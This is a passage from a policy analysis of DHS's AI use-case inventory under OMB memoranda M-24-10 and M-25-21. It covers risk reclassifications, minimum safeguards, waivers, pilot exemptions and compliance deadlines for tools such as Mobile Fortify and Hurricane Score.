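DHS continued this practice under M-25-21. Its *Open Source and Social Media Analysis* describes a CBP tool that searches large amounts of online data for security threats and reasons to refuse a person entry. DHS classified the tool as high-impact even though CBP staff review what it finds and the output is not the "sole basis" for any action.

DHS also appears to have changed its view of translation. Just Security reported that DHS had classified a real-time translation tool, then in development at ICE, as not rights-impacting, partly because staff would not use it alone for vital materials. In July 2026, FedScoop described what seems to be the same tool as high-impact. By then it was in use in immigration interviews. The later classification fits M-25-21, under which translation is presumed to be high-impact when the conversation directly informs an agency decision.

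Under the rules' wording, human review alone does not take a use out of the high-impact category, but DHS may exclude a use if the AI's output plays a minor part in the decision. DHS's justification for ELITE relies on both arguments. The claim that officers check the addresses is weak support on its own. The claim that the AI only extracts addresses could be enough, depending on how much independent evidence officers usually have before they act on a lead. The inventory entry has no figures on that evidence or on how often the extracted addresses are wrong.

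### The reclassifications of July 2026

DHS revised its AI inventory in July 2026 and changed the risk category of several use cases. FedScoop found that a few had moved from the high-impact category to the one for uses presumed high-impact but determined not to be, and that only one had moved to a higher-risk category.

CBP made the least transparent change when it downgraded the use case Traveler Self-Service Mobile Identity without giving a reason and deleted its earlier disclosures about the safeguards. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology called this possibly "the most troubling entry in the set". The downgrade may have been correct, but the public has no way to judge it.

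The missing reason also seems hard to reconcile with M-25-21, which requires agencies to publish a summary of each determination and its justification, to the extent that law and government policy allow. Bowman told FedScoop that every downgrade should have at least a written justification. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) argue more broadly in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that DHS and ICE have fallen short of even the Trump administration's minimal transparency standards.

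DHS did explain its downgrade of the Consular Consolidated Database. USCIS officers use this tool when they screen visa applications, and it applies face recognition to detect fraud. DHS says it works as an advanced search function for applicant data and that its outputs are not a principal basis for any decision or action. This reasoning is the same as for ELITE and has the same weakness, because a search result can be a principal basis for a decision if it is the main reason an officer suspects fraud.

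The use case that moved up was Answer Engine, a TSA screening tool that went live on June 11, 2026. DHS gave no reason for this change either, but it did add information on the tool's safeguards. Bowman saw the change as evidence that reclassification can work and said that in this case "the inventory got more honest". He was less satisfied with the department's statement that an appeal process was not applicable, because the tool could contribute to someone being detained or prevented from traveling.

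## Required safeguards, extensions and waivers

Once DHS places a use case in a risk category, the component must follow OMB's minimum practices or stop using the AI. M-24-10 listed 15 practices, nine for all AI in a risk category and six more for AI that affected rights. M-25-21 reduced the list to seven, which apply to every high-impact use.

### What the minimum practices demand

The basic sequence is similar under both memoranda. Before launch, the component writes down what the AI is for, tests it under realistic conditions and has someone outside the development team review the work. A component that cannot see a vendor's code or data must test the system from outside, for example by querying it and studying the output. After launch, the component monitors the system, trains the staff who act on its output and keeps people accountable for the decisions.

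| Safeguard | M-24-10 | M-25-21 |
|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | Covers purpose, benefits, risks and data; no use unless benefits meaningfully outweigh risks | Covers purpose, benefits, data, costs and effects on privacy and civil rights; an official signs to accept the risk |
| Testing before launch | In conditions as close as possible to real use | Must reflect expected real-world outcomes |
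| Independent review | Covers the impact assessment and the test results | Covers the impact assessment |
| Monitoring | Ongoing, with human review and new tests at least once a year | Testing and periodic human review "where feasible" |
| Staff training | Specific to the system; must address problems such as automation bias | Specific to the system |
| Human oversight | Agency identifies what the AI may not do without a human; a fail-safe where nobody can intervene at once | Oversight suited to the use; a fail-safe when practicable and consistent with existing agency practices |
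| Bias | For rights-impacting AI, tests for disparities between demographic groups, and continued monitoring | No separate test; impact assessment covers data on protected classes and plans against unlawful discrimination |
| Notice | Notice to people who interact with the AI and, for rights-impacting AI, to those it harms | No such practice |
| Appeal | For rights-impacting AI, human review and a possible remedy, where practicable | Human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate |
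| Opting out | For rights-impacting AI, a human alternative, where practicable | No such practice |
| Public feedback | For rights-impacting AI, consultation with affected communities | A way for users and the public to comment, where appropriate |

The most important omission from M-25-21 is the bias test. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026) also points out that the memo does not repeat M-24-10's explicit duty to check for disparities in performance. Agencies must still monitor for violations of civil rights law, but a DHS component could do that without measuring whether its face-matching system makes more mistakes with one group than with another.

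The loss of individual notice also weakens the right to appeal, since people are unlikely to contest an AI output they don't know about. M-24-10 required agencies to notify people when AI led to an adverse decision about them, as far as law and government policy allowed. Its opt-out rule had wider exceptions, including one for AI used solely in criminal investigations. But immigration arrests are often civil, so ICE could not have relied on that exception for all its work.

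DHS has its own opt-out rule for face recognition. Hysen wrote that the department's 2023 directive gives US citizens the right to refuse it in certain uses outside law enforcement. OMB's change does not remove that right, but the right as he described it does not cover noncitizens.

M-25-21 improves on M-24-10 in one respect. The official who accepts the risk of an AI use must sign the impact assessment after receiving any comments from the independent reviewer. If the AI later harms someone, investigators can find out who approved it and what that person had been told.

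### Extensions, waivers and pilots

Under M-24-10, an agency could ask OMB for an extension of up to one year for a particular use of AI that could not feasibly comply in time. The agency had to apply before October 15, 2024, justify the delay, describe how it was limiting the risk in the meantime and submit a plan for full compliance. OMB would not renew an extension. M-25-21 has no extensions, though it gave every agency a year to comply.

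A waiver can last much longer than an extension. Under both memoranda, the CAIO may excuse a use from one or more practices after a written risk assessment specific to the system and its context. The CAIO must find either that following the practice would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or that it would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The second ground is easier to apply broadly, because the CAIO does not have to show that the public is no worse off. DHS could describe much of its law enforcement work as critical.

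OMB limits this power mainly through procedure. The CAIO cannot delegate the decision and must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days. The CAIO must also certify every year that the waiver is still valid, and reassess it if conditions change significantly. The agency must publish a summary and justification of each waiver, as far as law and government policy allow, or state publicly that it has no waivers.

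Under DHS's 2025 compliance plan, according to FedScoop, the CAIO consults the component's senior AI official and other officials about a waiver, then documents the decision with a risk assessment. DHS also promised to list waived practices in its inventory and re-evaluate them annually. Most of this restates OMB's rules, and FedScoop's account does not indicate that the privacy office or anyone else can block a waiver. The plan named McCord, the CIO at the time, as CAIO, so the official who ran the department's technology could also excuse it from safeguards.

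Hysen reported in December 2024 that he had issued no waivers for deployed uses. DHS did not make clear in its 2025 plan whether it had issued any since. This was not unusual, as FedScoop found no agency that acknowledged approving a waiver and only four that confirmed they had not needed one. FedScoop's reports on the 2026 inventories do not mention a DHS waiver, but this is weak evidence that none exists, because DHS could have reported one to OMB and withheld the public summary on legal or policy grounds.

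M-24-10 had treated pilots as a way to finish testing, with strong safeguards in place. M-25-21 added an exemption for them. A pilot must be limited in scale and duration, and the CAIO must certify it and track the certification centrally. People should be able to opt in and out "when possible", and the agency must apply the minimum practices "where practicable".

The pilot exemption is less transparent than a waiver. M-25-21 does not define "limited", and it does not require the agency to publish the certification or report it to OMB within 30 days. A pilot can also last a long time. For example, a Coast Guard tool for spotting people in distress in the water was still listed by DHS as a pilot in January 2026, but FedScoop later reported that it had been operational since September 2024.

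### The first deadline, December 1, 2024

Two weeks after the first deadline, DHS had 29 deployed uses in a risk category. Hysen reported that 24 of them complied with the minimum practices. Of these, 14 involved face recognition or face capture, which DHS had already reviewed under its own directive, and ten had gone through a new department-wide review. OMB had granted extensions to December 1, 2025, for the other five:

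- CBP Translate, an app for informal conversations between CBP officers and people who speak another language;
- Babel, which CBP uses to search social media and other open sources for information on people its officers have already identified as being of interest;
- Fivecast ONYX, another CBP tool for the same kind of search;
- Passive Body Scanner, which helps CBP find weapons and other concealed objects on pedestrians and can lead to a pat-down;
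- Video Analysis Tool, which ICE's investigative branch uses to extract faces from video evidence so that investigators can compare them with federal databases.

DHS needed further basic information from vendors about the models' training data, accuracy and continued performance. The components kept using the tools while DHS tried to obtain it.

CBP planned to stop using Fivecast ONYX in 2025 because of budget constraints. Hysen expected the other tools to comply well before their extensions ran out, but it is unclear whether they did. The extensions' December 2025 end date probably no longer applied anyway, because Vought rescinded M-24-10 in April 2025 and set a new deadline of April 2026.

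### Hurricane Score

The best-documented effect of the first deadline is the bias test of Hurricane Score, a model ICE had used since February 2019 on people it monitored electronically instead of detaining them. The model rated each person's risk of absconding from one (lowest) to five (highest), using factors including how often the person had violated the monitoring program's terms, how long they had been in the program and whether they had a travel document.

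The model had therefore been in use for more than five years when the 2024 review found that ICE was not testing it enough for bias. After the new test found no demographic bias, Hysen said ICE would keep repeating the test.

This was the right kind of test because it compared the scores with who had actually absconded, but a model can be equally accurate for two groups and still lead to unequal treatment. Suppose it misclassifies 20 out of 100 people in each group. If most of the errors in the first group are people wrongly rated as likely to abscond, and most in the second are people wrongly rated as unlikely to, many more people in the first group could face stricter supervision without good reason. Hysen did not report the two kinds of error separately, so his account does not rule this out.

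M-25-21 no longer explicitly requires this test, and it is not known whether ICE continued it. By July 2026, ICE had retired the model. FedScoop's report gives no official reason. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution guessed that the model had not helped ICE as intended. ICE might also have wanted to avoid the work of complying with M-25-21, but no direct evidence supports either explanation.

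### The second deadline and Mobile Fortify

Mobile Fortify was the most prominent test of the second deadline, April 3, 2026. Immigration agents use the app to photograph a person's face, fingerprints or identity documents and compare them with government records. A false match could lead an agent to detain the wrong person.

ICE began using the app on May 20, 2025, but many of the safeguards were still missing in January 2026. FedScoop found in the inventory that ICE had not finished its impact assessment or identified the app's potential impacts. ICE was still developing procedures to monitor for security problems and violations of privacy or civil liberties. It had no fail-safe to reduce the risk of serious harm and no appeal process.

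M-24-10 would have required ICE to complete an impact assessment before launching such a tool. M-25-21 also requires an assessment before deployment, but it gave agencies until April 2026 to document that they were following the practices. DHS seems to have applied this grace period to new tools as well as existing ones. In January 2026, ICE also started using an AI tool to score job applicants' resumes while "pre-deployment" testing was still in progress. It had retired the tool by July.

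DHS published its updated inventory in July 2026, although EconoTimes dates the update to June 12. In it, DHS generally filled in the safeguard fields for high-impact uses. For Mobile Fortify, ICE now reported that "sufficient monitoring protocols have been established", but it gave no monitoring results or error rate.

ICE also stated that it does not own, train, test or evaluate the matching models, which CBP operates. The duty to test still applies, since M-25-21 sets out how agencies should test models they cannot access. CBP may have tested the models thoroughly, but Mobile Fortify depends on how well they work with the pictures ICE agents take in the field, and there are no public figures on that.

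The late update leaves it unclear what happened after April 3. DHS may have met the requirements on time but published late, suspended some tools, or kept using them without the required safeguards. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology told FedScoop that there should be "pretty big questions" about the period between April and July.

The delay alone does not prove a violation, because M-25-21 required agencies to document the practices by April 3 and be ready to report them to OMB, but not to update the public inventory that day. DHS could show whether it met the deadline by publishing the dates on which officials signed the impact assessments. It did not respond to FedScoop's request for comment.

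### The license plate tool

ICE's License Plate Capture and Analysis, a high-impact tool, became operational in September 2025. In the July update, ICE moved it back to the pilot stage without explanation and deleted the information on its safeguards. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology acknowledged that the deleted fields had all read "in-progress", so the public lost little detail, but people could at least see from them that ICE had not finished the safeguards.

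The change matters because M-25-21 exempts pilots from the minimum practices. ICE may have reduced the tool to a small trial, in which case the new label is correct. If ICE only changed the label, the tool does not qualify for the exemption, and ICE should have met the requirements or stopped using it. The public cannot tell which happened without knowing how many readers or searches the pilot involves, when it will end, and whether the CAIO certified it.

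The stages DHS reports for its AI tools may also be unreliable. In January 2026, the department listed ICE's real-time translation tool as not yet deployed, but that July it gave a deployment date of June 2025.

### The waiver clause in the department's own directive

The waivers described so far apply to OMB's minimum practices. In September 2026, DHS separately gave its CAIO the power to waive any requirement of Directive 139-08, including its outright prohibitions. Wilkinson reports one stated limit, which is that a waiver must be "consistent with law, regulation, and government-wide policy".

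Bowman objected that the CAIO could lift a ban indefinitely, without independent review by the privacy or civil rights offices and without telling Congress or the public. "A rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule", he told Wilkinson. Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, called the clause "a loophole big enough to drive a truck through". She expects that any competent CAIO could explain away a conflict with other policies in a written justification.

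Because M-25-21 is government-wide policy, the stated limit prevents the CAIO from using the clause to avoid OMB's minimum practices. The CAIO would have to follow OMB's waiver procedure instead. The limit also prevents the CAIO from authorizing unlawful discrimination or surveillance. The clause matters most where the directive is stricter than the law, as in its bans on "improper" large-scale monitoring and on using AI as the sole basis for enforcement. Even if the CAIO waived the sole-basis ban, M-25-21 would still require suitable human oversight for a high-impact use.

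Protection is weaker in the department's intelligence offices, which OMB exempts from the minimum practices. A waiver there could remove a safeguard that OMB's rules do not replace.

OMB requires specific grounds, annual certification and a public summary for its waivers. The critics' strongest point is that DHS could have adopted the same conditions for its own. No use of the clause has been reported.

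### What the Government Accountability Office checked

In *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, found incomplete or inaccurate data in the AI inventories of 15 agencies. It recommended that DHS include all the required information in its inventory and make sure the data followed the instructions. DHS agreed and sent its 2023 inventory in response, but GAO found that gaps remained. In a separate review, GAO checked two cybersecurity entries in DHS's inventory and found that one was not AI.

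EconoTimes reports that in February 2026, GAO found the required information in the inventory DHS had published in January. GAO's check may have been a follow-up to the 2023 recommendation, though EconoTimes does not connect the two. Including the information is an improvement, but GAO did not assess whether the systems worked well or what effects they had. A complete inventory can still show that an agency lacks safeguards, as the January entry for Mobile Fortify did.

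In October 2026, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford were much more critical in Just Security, an online law and policy journal, arguing that the inventory lacks the detail the public needs to judge the risks and effects of particular systems. In early 2025, an article in the journal had called the 2024 inventory "a significant achievement" compared with the previous one.

GAO's finding does not refute this criticism, because an agency can fill in the field on monitoring without reporting any results, as the later entry for Mobile Fortify shows. GAO's February review also came before the July update, in which ICE and CBP deleted safeguard information they had published.

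Readers also cannot tell from the published entries what DHS left out. According to EconoTimes, the department's inspector general had earlier found 66 use cases on the internal inventory that DHS had excluded from public reporting without a formal justification.
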